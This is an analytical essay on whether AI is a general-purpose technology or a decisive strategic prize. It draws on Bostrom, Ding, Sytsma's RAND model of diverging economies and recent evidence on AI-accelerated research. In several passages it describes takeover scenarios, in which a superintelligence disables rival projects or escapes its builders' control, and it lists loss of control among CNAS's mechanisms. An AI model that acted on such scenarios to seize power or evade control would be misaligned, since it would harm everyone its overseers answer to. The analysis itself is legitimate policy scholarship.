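# AI as a General-Purpose Technology and AGI as a Decisive Strategic Prize: Two Beliefs and What Safety Messaging Adds to Each

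## What are the two beliefs, and how can they be told apart?

Governments and investors have two reasons to care about artificial intelligence (AI). The general-purpose view is that AI matters because it is useful. It writes software, sifts intelligence reports, answers customers and helps to design drugs, and a country or company that uses it well can expect to be richer and better armed than one that uses it badly. People who hold the decisive-prize view expect AI to match humans at most mental work and then far surpass them, and they think whoever builds such a system first could gain enough power to dominate everyone else.

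The difference matters most to people who warn about the dangers of advanced AI. Anyone who warns that a machine could take over the world also implies that it would be very powerful, and some listeners will conclude that they should build it before a rival does. The harm depends on how much the warning changes what its audience would otherwise have believed. One argument is that warnings add little to the general-purpose view, because states and investors noticed AI as a tool without help from people worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. On this argument, the danger of speaking out lies mainly in spreading the idea of a decisive prize, which is much less obvious and which warnings may have carried to people who would otherwise never have taken it seriously.

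Testing that claim means finding out what other people believe, which is hard because people use the same words to express both beliefs. A minister who promises to win the AI race may want to sell more software, or may expect the winner to dominate the world.

### A technology that pays off as it spreads

Economists call steam power, electricity and computers general-purpose technologies. In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992; published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995), Bresnahan and Trajtenberg gave such technologies three characteristics. Jovanovic and Rousseau, who compared electricity with computing, restate them this way: the technology spreads to most sectors of the economy, it keeps improving and so keeps getting cheaper for its users, and it makes other inventions easier.

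None of those marks implies much advantage in being first by a few months. An electric motor does little for a factory until somebody rearranges the factory around it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites work on American manufacturing in which productivity gains came two to four decades after firms first adopted electricity. It adds that software spreads faster, as ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. On the general-purpose view, a country's return depends on diffusion, the spread of the technology through its economy, so a country can start late, buy the technology abroad and still do well.

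Military uses of AI also fit the belief that it is a general-purpose technology. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes how advanced AI could improve a military's planning, logistics, training and weapons production. A defence ministry can want all of that without believing that anyone will win outright, so military spending on AI is poor evidence of belief in a decisive prize.

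On the general-purpose view, competition over AI has no finish line. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) observe that "there is no GDP race". A race needs an end state that somebody reaches first, and the only one they can think of for AI is one competitor's lasting domination of the others. Without that end state, countries that come second can catch up in time.

The size of the expected benefit does not cleanly separate the two beliefs. Negele and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who predicts that AI will add 1.1 to 1.6 per cent to GDP over ten years, alongside forecasters who expect growth of well over 10 per cent a year. Someone who sees AI as a general-purpose technology could accept either forecast. But a country that grew at 10 per cent a year while its rivals stood still would fairly soon have a much larger economy than any of them, and Negele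 and colleagues also describe a possible world of "AGI-makers and AGI-takers" in which dependence on foreign systems becomes permanent. At the top of the range, the general-purpose view starts to resemble the belief in a decisive strategic prize, even without a single moment of victory.

### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

AGI has no agreed threshold. Negele and colleagues compare several definitions. OpenAI's requires a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which arguably includes physical labour. The *International AI Safety Report*, which a large panel of experts wrote for governments, refers to all or almost all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors require the cognitive range of a well-educated adult. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets a high bar, the level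 of the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, but also cites writers who think AGI already exists.

How AGI is defined changes the answer to almost every question about it. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey of AI researchers that gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They also describe 2024 war games in which players' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. If AGI already exists under some modest definition, then AGI in that sense has plainly not given anyone control of the world. A person can expect AGI next year, or think it arrived last year, and still hold the general-purpose view.

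Superintelligence is a much higher standard, meaning AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest it could be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice.

The link between the two beliefs is the intelligence explosion, rapid and self-reinforcing progress that begins when AI does the work of improving AI. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the first clear statement of the idea in 1965, in a passage that Gizmodo reprints. A machine that surpassed any person at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. "The first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make," Good wrote, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He also gave a reason to hurry,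 opening the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

Rendall and colleagues describe the modern version as several loops that could reinforce one another. AI could improve algorithms, chip quality, and the capacity to mass-produce chips. They think the early stages may have begun, given how much engineering AI coding agents now do. They cite the philosopher David Thorstad for one of the best arguments that no explosion will follow.

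The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as a lead, in technology and other things, big enough to bring "complete world domination". *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, adds two qualifications. The advantage is relative, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might give little advantage now. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the holder may have to be safe from every present and future attack. For example, several states could destroy much of the world with nuclear weapons, but none of them dominates it.

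### How publicity could do harm

Bostrom also supplied the main idea behind the claim about warnings. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues ways that true information can cause harm. One is the attention hazard, in which merely drawing attention to a potent idea raises the risk, even when the idea is already public. Somebody who wants to do harm or gain power has countless possible routes and does not know which are promising. If defenders talk constantly about viral weapons, they signal that viral weapons deserve a look. "It was already published" is therefore a weak defence for repeating an idea, since repetition makes people more likely to notice it. Bostrom also warns against clumsy secrecy, because an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the idea is valuable.

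Bostrom limits the concept to true information. If AGI would bring decisive power, a warning that leads a government to see this is an attention hazard in the strict sense. If it would not, the warning has spread a false belief, and the government may race for a prize that does not exist. Since a needless race could still be dangerous, it makes sense to use the term for both cases, as long as nobody takes the harm as proof that the prize is real.

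### Six beliefs inside the decisive-prize view

The decisive-prize view has parts, and a person can accept some of them and reject others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind the case for racing to AGI. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, trace step by step how a lead in AI would become dominance. Between them they yield six things that a believer has to accept about the technology:

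1. Building AGI is feasible.
2. It is near.
3. AI will take over the work of improving AI, and progress will then speed up sharply.
4. Whoever reaches that point first will stay ahead.
5. The lead will convert into military and economic power that no rival can withstand.
6. The builder will keep control of the system.

Skeptics of the belief in AGI as a decisive prize reject different parts of it. Amadori and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Ng putting AGI many decades away. That timeline removes the urgency without denying that AGI is feasible. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that protect a nuclear deterrent, so it could arrive soon and still not give its owner dominance over rivals. Other analysts they cite expect espionage to wipe out any lead. Eliezer Yudkowsky,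 who has warned about AI for more than two decades, accepts that superintelligence is possible and would be overwhelmingly powerful, but he denies that its builder would control it, in which case the first to build it would win nothing.

The whole chain is less likely to hold than any single link. If each of the six links has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones above it, the chain has a 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent, chance; at 90 per cent each, it has about a 53 per cent chance. The links do support one another, though. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that expecting an intelligence explosion makes it more plausible both that AGI is near and that it brings a decisive advantage, so an argument that convinces a listener of that one point can make the whole chain more plausible to them. Nobody has to be sure before acting, either. A treasury that puts the odds of a decisive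 prize at one in twenty might still consider a crash programme cheap insurance, and to outsiders it would look much like a treasury that was convinced.

Believing in the prize is also not enough reason to race for it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's other two assumptions, about rivals, are that it matters enormously who wins and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. An official who agreed with them could accept all six beliefs about the technology and still want a treaty.

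### Signs an outsider can check

Slogans are almost useless as evidence of which belief someone holds. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which a software exporter and someone who thinks AI could bring world domination could both endorse. Budgets, rules and organisation charts are better evidence, especially where they reflect a policy that would make sense under one belief and be foolish under the other.

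| What to look at | The general-purpose view predicts | The decisive-prize view predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public money | Adoption by firms and agencies, training, skills | A crash programme to build AGI first |
| Computing power | Many owners and many users | A few huge sites under central control |
| Knowledge and sales | Exports, open models, shared standards | Secrecy, close guard over trained models |
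| Rivals' projects | Competition for customers and allies | Plans to sabotage them before they finish |
| A lead of a few months | Welcome, but worth little | Worth almost any price |

The secrecy and sabotage rows best distinguish the two beliefs. Secrecy slows diffusion, which means lost growth and exports for a government that sees AI mainly as a useful technology. Sabotaging another country's data centres risks war, and hardly anyone would run that risk for a somewhat better software industry. For individuals, a good test is how much they value a lead of a few months. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for an American push to superintelligence in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote there, as Amadori and colleagues quote him, that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive", a claim nobody makes about electrification.

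Each sign alone is weak evidence, because it has other possible explanations. Companies keep secrets from competitors whatever they think about AGI, and very large data centres can be cheaper to run per unit of computing than small ones.

Export controls on advanced chips fit both views, as do subsidies for power stations and data centres and visas for foreign researchers. A government that regards AI as a broad economic and military technology may want export controls to slow a hostile army and protect its own industry, while one that believes in a decisive prize wants to protect its lead in the race to AGI. Officials with opposite beliefs could draft the same rule without noticing that they disagreed. Amadori and colleagues quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh to the effect that people who regard superintelligence as fantasy will still find reasons for some of the same actions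 in ordinary strategic competition. The reasoning behind a control can be better evidence of a government's belief than the control itself. Denying chips to a rival hurts it now but pushes it to build its own chip industry, which may leave it stronger in fifteen years. That trade-off looks attractive if AGI is three years away, and much less so if AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity.

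### Cases that straddle the line

The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo to the US president, shows that a real document can mix the two beliefs. The project is a policy group founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The memo presents AGI as "the next general purpose technology that will drive economies", following mechanisation, electrification and digitisation. It compares the United States and China on adoption, electricity supply and 5G networks, and proposes an infrastructure bank that would offer cheap loans. All of this belongs to the general-purpose view.

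The rest of the memo fits the other column of the table. The group wants several "moonshot" programmes in the style of the Manhattan Project, and an AGI computing cluster on a military base under a general. It wants the agencies that stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons to cover AGI too. It also proposes an "AGI attack framework" that would give the president options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems. The framework would apply only to systems that an enemy has weaponised against the United States, which is narrower than sabotaging a rival for getting ahead. The group promises "dominance for the next century" in return.

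The group never argues that AI will speed up AI research or that a short lead will become permanent. It proposes the remedies of the decisive-prize view without the reasoning that would justify them, and it also insists that the moonshots are affordable and can run in parallel. Most likely, the group used AGI as a strong word for AI and chose the most impressive precedents in American history. Someone who counted every official mention of AGI as belief in a decisive prize would misread this memo, at least in part.

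The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is ambiguous in a similar way. The last four characters mean artificial intelligence, and 通用 means something like all-purpose or in general use, as in the Chinese terms for interchangeable parts and General Motors. "General-purpose AI" is therefore at least as natural a reading as "AGI". A Chinese official who calls for more 通用人工智能 may mean machines that equal human beings, or may mean chatbots and other versatile models for use across industry, and translating the term as "AGI" hides the second possibility. The memo counts the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose Chinese name contains the phrase, as a national programme with an open ambition to achieve AGI. That may well be right, but the name alone doesn't show it. The EU's term "general-purpose AI models" can cause the same confusion. Negele and colleagues warn that these models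 need only perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, which is far short of AGI.

*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) tries to clarify the English term "AGI" by splitting it in two. "Low-AGI" is a commercial product or service, and "high-AGI" is a sovereign lever of power built for defence and intelligence. The split helps only up to a point, because it separates commerce from the state, and a state can run a secret military system without expecting it to bring a permanent strategic advantage.

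### Dominance, extinction and replacement

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion on AI into three doctrines. They work for ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and for the AI company Conjecture. They built the scheme from published statements and did not count how many experts hold each view, but it is still useful for describing the range of positions.

The dominance doctrine is almost identical to the decisive-prize view. Its adherents expect that superintelligence will arrive soon, that automated AI research will increase the leader's advantage, and that the leader will be able to disarm everyone else easily.

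The replacement doctrine comes closest to the general-purpose view. Its adherents expect AI to take over tasks that people now do, faster and at lower cost, while states, markets and military balances go on working roughly as before. They range from people who foresee modest automation to people who foresee the end of most paid work, provided they also expect humanity to survive and nobody to conquer the world. Governments that hold this view would treat AI as what Amadori and colleagues call a "standard" technological race, worth running for ordinary reasons.

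The same person can appear under more than one heading, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, appears under all three. Amadori and colleagues count his essay on AI's benefits as replacement, because in it science speeds up and the existing order survives. Under dominance, they quote his remark that a "temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". They also list his estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation, including through misuse. These statements are compatible because they are predictions about different steps in the chain of events, but an audience may remember only one of them.

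In the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of superintelligence and dies out or loses its power for good. Its adherents largely agree with the dominance camp about how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will become. According to Amadori and colleagues, nearly everyone who expects superintelligence soon also expects that an unaligned one, meaning one that does not act as its makers intend, would be uncontrollable. The two camps disagree about whether somebody will solve that problem in time. So a listener who accepts the whole extinction argument except its pessimism about control ends up with the dominance doctrine. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who has long funded work on AI risk, has raised a similar worry about warnings of this kind. A listener who starts from the replacement doctrine would have to change their mind about far more to get there: how soon superintelligence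 will come, how fast it will improve, and whether a lead in it could ever be decisive.

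## When does a lead in a technology fade, and when could it become permanent?

Most technological leads fade. Britain industrialised first but had lost its productivity lead to the United States by the early twentieth century. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. Anyone who holds the decisive-prize view has to explain why the first to automate AI research would stay ahead, and why being ahead would bring power that no rival could resist.

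### The states that adopted widely

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has the best-known account of how general-purpose technologies shift power between states. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the state that gains most from such a technology is the one that gets it into the most workplaces, because the payoff comes late and from many industries at once. That requires a large supply of ordinary engineers and technicians who can adapt new machines to local jobs, and a few brilliant inventors can't replace them. Ding thinks general-purpose technologies fit badly with an older theory, in which a state rises by dominating a young industry and living off the monopoly profits.

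Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. He attributes Britain's rise to the gradual spread of iron machinery through many trades, and to the mechanics and millwrights who could build and repair it. The usual explanation is the cotton industry's rapid growth and large exports. France had excellent scientists but fewer people with these practical skills.

In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, especially synthetic dyes, but the United States became the productivity leader. Under the older theory, Germany should have pulled ahead. Ding argues that the United States led because its firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, helped by colleges that trained large numbers of mechanical engineers.

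Japan's challenge a century later looks most like today's argument about AI. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Wellisz (2024) recalls the fear in 1980s Washington that Japan would become the leading economic power through consumer electronics and semiconductors. Japan took much of both markets but never overtook the United States in productivity. According to Ding, American firms and offices used computers more widely, and American universities trained more people to program them.

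Three cases are not many, and they don't all separate the two theories cleanly. Britain was good at inventing as well as adopting, and the United States had a huge home market and cheap resources as well as its engineers. Ding also claims less than some of his readers do. In a 2025 interview with ECIPE, a Brussels trade policy think tank, he said the book is about how new technology helped Britain lead in productivity, not everything that made Britain a great power. More importantly for AI, nobody in these cases had a technology that could do the engineers' work. If AI can write the software that fits AI into a hospital or a factory, then the shortage of skilled adapters, which Ding's theory depends on, may matter much less.

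### Normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, drew on Ding in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity, the internet and other general-purpose technologies did. They separate three steps that happen at different speeds: inventing new methods, such as large language models, developing products that use them, and getting people and firms to adopt those products. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay for the same institute, gives some reasons why a new capability takes time to affect the economy, including that somebody has to build a product, firms have to reorganise their work, and regulators have to allow it.

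An AI system that improves its own design removes only the limits inside the system. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside it and should stay there. A drug trial, for example, takes years no matter how clever the drug's designer was. So on their view, even a true intelligence explosion in one laboratory would reach the rest of the economy slowly, giving rivals time to respond.

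The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research leads to superintelligence within a few years. In its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group denies both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since shifted their emphasis. They founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, and in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they expect AI to keep improving quickly. They also say they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, and plan to measure it. They sort people's opinions by how seriously they take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. They say many heads of AI companies, and some of the industry's fiercest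 critics, take the potential seriously but give little weight to the bottlenecks. These critics concentrate on slowing AI down because they too assume that a capable enough system would overcome every obstacle. People who want to protect existing professions and rules from disruption tend to do the opposite. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously.

Their view is mainly about how fast AI changes society and less about which country ends up ahead. Slow adoption helps a follower only if the follower copies faster than the leader adopts. If both are slow, the gap between them can last a long time without either having won anything.

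### Bostrom's argument for a decisive lead

Nick Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) starts from the intelligence explosion. He treats the speed of progress as the effort put into improving a system divided by the difficulty of improving it, so an explosion can occur only if effort grows faster than difficulty.

Bostrom then compares that speed with the usual gap between competitors. In past technology races, the runner-up was typically a few months to a few years behind. If a system goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, a project three months ahead will have finished before the next one's progress takes off. If the same change takes decades, several projects will probably go through it side by side. For anything in between, Bostrom thinks either outcome is possible.

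The leader then has to use the lead. Bostrom expects a superintelligent system to be very good at strategy, persuasion, hacking and inventing new technology, including technology for stopping rival projects. He notes that the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to halt the Soviet programme, but he thinks human leaders hold back for reasons, such as caution and uncertainty about the outcome, that might not restrain a machine pursuing a goal.

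Sceptics mostly doubt that a leader can secure its advantage before rivals catch up. They say that rivals imitate, researchers take what they know to new jobs, capital crosses borders, and large organisations are slow to exploit what they have. An article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, adds that weapons developed in one country have always spread quickly to others with the means to build them. Digital technology is easier to copy, so the rewards for a temporary lead should be small. On this view, only a sudden jump could produce a decisive advantage.

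Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, disputed that last step in *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage* (2019). He argued that progress can be smooth and still be fast, and that the faster it is, the further behind a fixed delay leaves a rival. If progress runs at thirty times its old speed, a rival who is one year behind is behind by thirty years of progress at the old speed, roughly the gap between the biplanes of 1918 and the jets of 1948.

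Kokotajlo's argument works only if rivals' delay stays about the same. But rivals can use AI too, and copying may speed up along with everything else. If a rival's delay shrinks from a year to two weeks while progress speeds up thirtyfold, the leader gains almost nothing. The disagreement is therefore about whether progress speeds up by a larger factor than the delay shrinks, which can be written as an equation.

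### RAND's model of two competing economies

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a RAND report, the economist Tobias Sytsma asks when a head start in AGI becomes a gap that the follower cannot close. He calls that situation a decisive economic advantage. It is weaker than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, since a country could have an income lead that no one could close and still be unable to force anyone to do anything.

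The model has a leader bloc and a follower bloc. Each produces goods from capital and labour, and AI workers can do any job that human workers can. Sytsma tracks two gaps between the blocs:

- The technology gap, written Δx, is how much more the leader's technology gets out of each unit of labour.
- The deployment gap, Δz, is how much more AI labour the leader has put to work, relative to its population.

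Δx and Δz are both logarithms of ratios. Zero means the blocs are level, 0.7 means the leader is about twice as good, and 4.6 means it is about a hundred times as good. If capital moves quickly to wherever it is most productive, and costs the same in both blocs, the gap in income per person is Δx + Δz.

The two gaps then change each year according to two equations:

yearly change in Δx = λx·Δx + β·Δz

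yearly change in Δz = ρ·Δx + λz·Δz

The four other symbols are fixed numbers:

- λx is what the technology gap does by itself. A negative value means that copying and leaks close it: at −0.14 it halves about every five years. A positive value means that better AI helps the leader build better AI faster than the follower can copy, so the gap feeds itself. This is the model's version of an intelligence explosion.
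- λz is the same thing for the deployment gap. Sytsma always makes it negative, because latecomers adopt and leaders run out of places to put AI.
- β is how much the leader learns from having more AI in use, for instance through data from its customers.
- ρ is how much better technology helps the leader to deploy more of it. The quarrel over normal technology is largely about ρ, which Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably put low.

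Sytsma also gives the leader a temporary head start in both gaps. After it fades, the gaps close only if λx + λz is less than zero and λx × λz is greater than β × ρ.

When both λs are negative, the multiplication test shows whether the two gaps can shrink at the same time. The technology gap shrinks only while the deployment gap is small enough relative to it, because otherwise learning from deployment outweighs copying. Likewise, the deployment gap shrinks only while the technology gap is small enough relative to it. Some ratio between the gaps meets both conditions exactly when λx × λz exceeds β × ρ. The addition test rules out the case in which both λs are positive, because their product could then pass the multiplication test while both gaps grew.

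Sytsma gives illustrative values for several stories about AGI. With plenty of hardware, they come out like this:

| Story | λx | λz | β | ρ | λx × λz | β × ρ | Gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling wall (AI progress stalls) | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0625 | 0.005 | Close |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0225 | 0.08 | Widen |
| Flywheel | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.81 | Widen |
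| Intelligence explosion | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 0.01 | Widen |

In the scaling-wall story, the remaining lead halves about every four years. In the flywheel story, deployment improves the technology and better technology brings more deployment, so strongly that the gaps double about once a year. This happens even though technology leaks to the follower fairly fast and there is nothing resembling an intelligence explosion. Since the gaps are logarithms, doubling one squares the ratio. A leader 1.5 times as rich as the follower becomes 2.25 times as rich, then 5 times, and after about three and a half doublings it is 100 times as rich.

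The intelligence explosion fails both tests. λz is always negative, so any positive λx makes λx × λz negative, while β × ρ can't be less than zero. In this model, a positive λx is therefore enough by itself to make the lead grow.

### When hardware is scarce

The row for the stable gap looks wrong, since a stable gap shouldn't widen. The gap is stable only because Sytsma also assumes that chips, data centres and power are in short supply, and a bloc cannot deploy AI without the machines to run it.

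To handle this, the model needs a third gap, Δh, for hardware capacity, and three new parameters. λh is how fast a hardware lead fades by itself, τ is how strongly a shortage holds back deployment, and μ is how much of an income advantage the leader turns into extra hardware. Sytsma's range for μ corresponds to spending between 0.3 and 10 per cent of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. When hardware is the bottleneck, a bloc learns from the AI it can run, and the main test becomes whether λx × (λh + μ) is greater than β × μ.

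For the stable gap, λh is −0.15 and μ is 0.05, which gives 0.015 against 0.01. The gap closes, but it would take about thirty years to halve. For the flywheel, λh is −0.2 and μ is 0.1, which gives 0.02 against 0.09, so the lead keeps growing even though hardware is scarce.

A leader can make its lead last by reinvesting in hardware. It spends its extra income on data centres, which let it run more AI. Using that AI teaches the leader how to improve it, and the improvements bring in more income. A poorer follower faces the same chip shortage but doesn't have the money to overcome it. In Sytsma's model, chip shortages can therefore protect the richest competitor's lead, though they can also keep competitors close together, as people often assume.

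Slow capital markets matter less than one might expect. They delay the widening of the income gap, but they don't change whether it widens.

### What the simulations can and cannot tell us

Nobody knows the right values for the model's parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, drawing the values at random from wide ranges. He varied the head start from three months to two years and tested each length with both fast and slow capital markets.

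About a fifth of the runs converged. In about another 28 per cent, the lead grew slowly, and after twenty years the leader was on average only 30 per cent richer. Sytsma counts these runs as decisive economic advantages because the gap would keep widening, though few policymakers would call a 30 per cent lead decisive. In the remaining 2,024 runs, about half of the total, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within twenty years, which requires it to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year.

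Of those 2,024 runs, 1,942 (96 per cent) had a positive λx. Of the rest, hardware reinvestment accounted for 80 and the pure flywheel for two. The flywheel usually runs out of hardware before it gets that far, and reinvestment then takes over. A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how many runs converged, which fits Sytsma's claim that a decisive advantage is different in kind from a big head start.

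These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so they shouldn't be read as odds. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and about 62 per cent of that range is above zero, so about 62 per cent of the runs were bound to diverge whatever their other settings. An even draw gives around 2,500 runs with a positive λx, and more than three-quarters of them reached the 100-fold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative λx, only 82 did, or about 5 per cent. Whether λx is positive in the real world therefore matters far more than any overall share.

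The ranges for β and ρ also make divergence more likely. Sytsma drew both uniformly from 0 to 1 and says they have no empirical precedent. The average of β × ρ is therefore 0.25, while the largest λx × λz his ranges allow, when both are negative, is about 0.11. With unlimited hardware, a typical draw would diverge without an intelligence explosion. Many of the runs that converged presumably did so because hardware was scarce.

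The top of the range for λx is also a guess, though a more elaborate one. Sytsma starts from an estimate by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that AI software improves enough to double effective computing power every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year, and that automating the research might multiply this by three to six. He takes a fourfold speed-up, which adds three times the original rate. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for the economy's technology in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up survives as a gap after rivals have copied what they can. That gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5. But Bostrom and the sceptics disagree about how much of a lead survives copying, and Sytsma assumes a quarter for simplicity. There is also a problem with the units. The calculation gives the speed at which the gap widens, whereas λx is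 that speed per unit of existing gap, and the two are equal only when the leader's technology is already about 2.7 times as good.

The model makes some larger simplifications:

- AI can replace human labour completely. Sytsma also works through a version where it can't, and finds that a decisive advantage is still possible but may arrive differently.
- The feedbacks keep the same strength however wide the gap becomes. If followers caught up faster from further behind, fewer cases would diverge, and endless divergence would become a very large but finite gap.
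- Each economy makes a single good, innovation comes without surprises, and the blocs don't trade with each other.
- Governments don't react, allies don't pool their resources, and nobody goes to war.
- AGI does what its operators intend and stays under their control.

The last of these assumes that the builders solve the problem behind Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection to racing, and Sytsma says that his findings hold only if they do.

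He also tested whether a follower could stop the gap from widening, by taking each run that had ended with a 100-fold gap and letting the follower intervene once the leader was five times as rich. A strong package that slowed the leader's research and restricted its hardware prevented the 100-fold gap in 93 per cent of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only about 12 per cent of the runs with one. A gentler strategy, keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, did much worse in both kinds of run. Acting earlier helped, but even strong, early action prevented the gap in only about a quarter of the runs with an intelligence explosion.

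### Is the gap feeding itself now?

A lot therefore depends on the sign of λx. AI is already speeding up AI research, at least inside the leading companies. The evaluator METR, which had access to internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research.

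In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company said that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern and was aiming for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

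Kapoor and colleagues have evidence to the contrary. They had frontier agents do open-ended research and write papers, which expert reviewers rejected without hesitation. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check and tasks that need judgment. METR's estimate also concerns well-specified tasks. If choosing what to work on is the hard part of research, the loop still includes a human.

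These figures don't determine the sign of λx, because λx describes the gap between two competitors and each figure describes only one. If the follower's research speeds up just as much, the loop may exist without giving the leader a lasting advantage.

The leading American companies have stayed close to each other. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reported that it had set a record on an index that combines many benchmarks. By 17 November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) rated OpenAI's newest model roughly level with it. If AI were already speeding up AI research enough for a leader to improve faster than rivals could copy it, one of the two companies should be pulling ahead. Neither company releases its strongest models, though, so a private lead could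 be larger than a public one.

The gap between countries is wider. The best models with downloadable weights are Chinese, and they trail the strongest public American models by some months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, first among open-weight models in early December.

Kokotajlo points out that the technology gap is the delay multiplied by the speed of progress, so the gap can grow even if the delay stays the same. If progress at the frontier has doubled in speed and China is still the same number of months behind, the technology gap has doubled too. With progress twice as fast, the gap is closing only if the delay has shrunk by more than half. To tell whether it is closing, we need to know how the delay has changed as progress sped up, which we can't learn from a single measurement,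 however accurate.

China's shortage of chips may matter as much as research feedback. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. *The Business Times* (November 2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. If the gap widened because of this shortage, it would do so through the hardware route, which works even when λx is negative and which Sytsma finds much easier for a follower to interrupt.

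Secrecy could quickly make leads last longer. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it might speed up other developers. Published papers and departing staff are two of the main ways that rivals have caught up in the past. If the methods for automating research stay inside a few companies, copying slows down and λx rises, even if the AI itself gets no better.

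On balance, the research loop has started at the leading companies, but nobody has shown that it produces advances faster than rivals can copy them. A year ago it was much harder to say that the loop had started, and this change is a reason to take a positive λx seriously even though the question of speed is still open.

### Turning a lead into power

A country with a permanent lead in income or technology must still turn that lead into power over other states. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines what the United States or China would gain. It concludes that building AGI would not automatically bring dominance. The country that has it must find specific valuable tasks that AGI can do at a lower cost than the alternatives, and will sometimes fail to turn AGI into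 power.

CNAS proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance of power:

1. faster economic growth and greater productive capacity;
2. influence over the world's information;
3. new military capabilities;
4. large-scale misalignment or loss of control;
5. political effects that follow from the rest.

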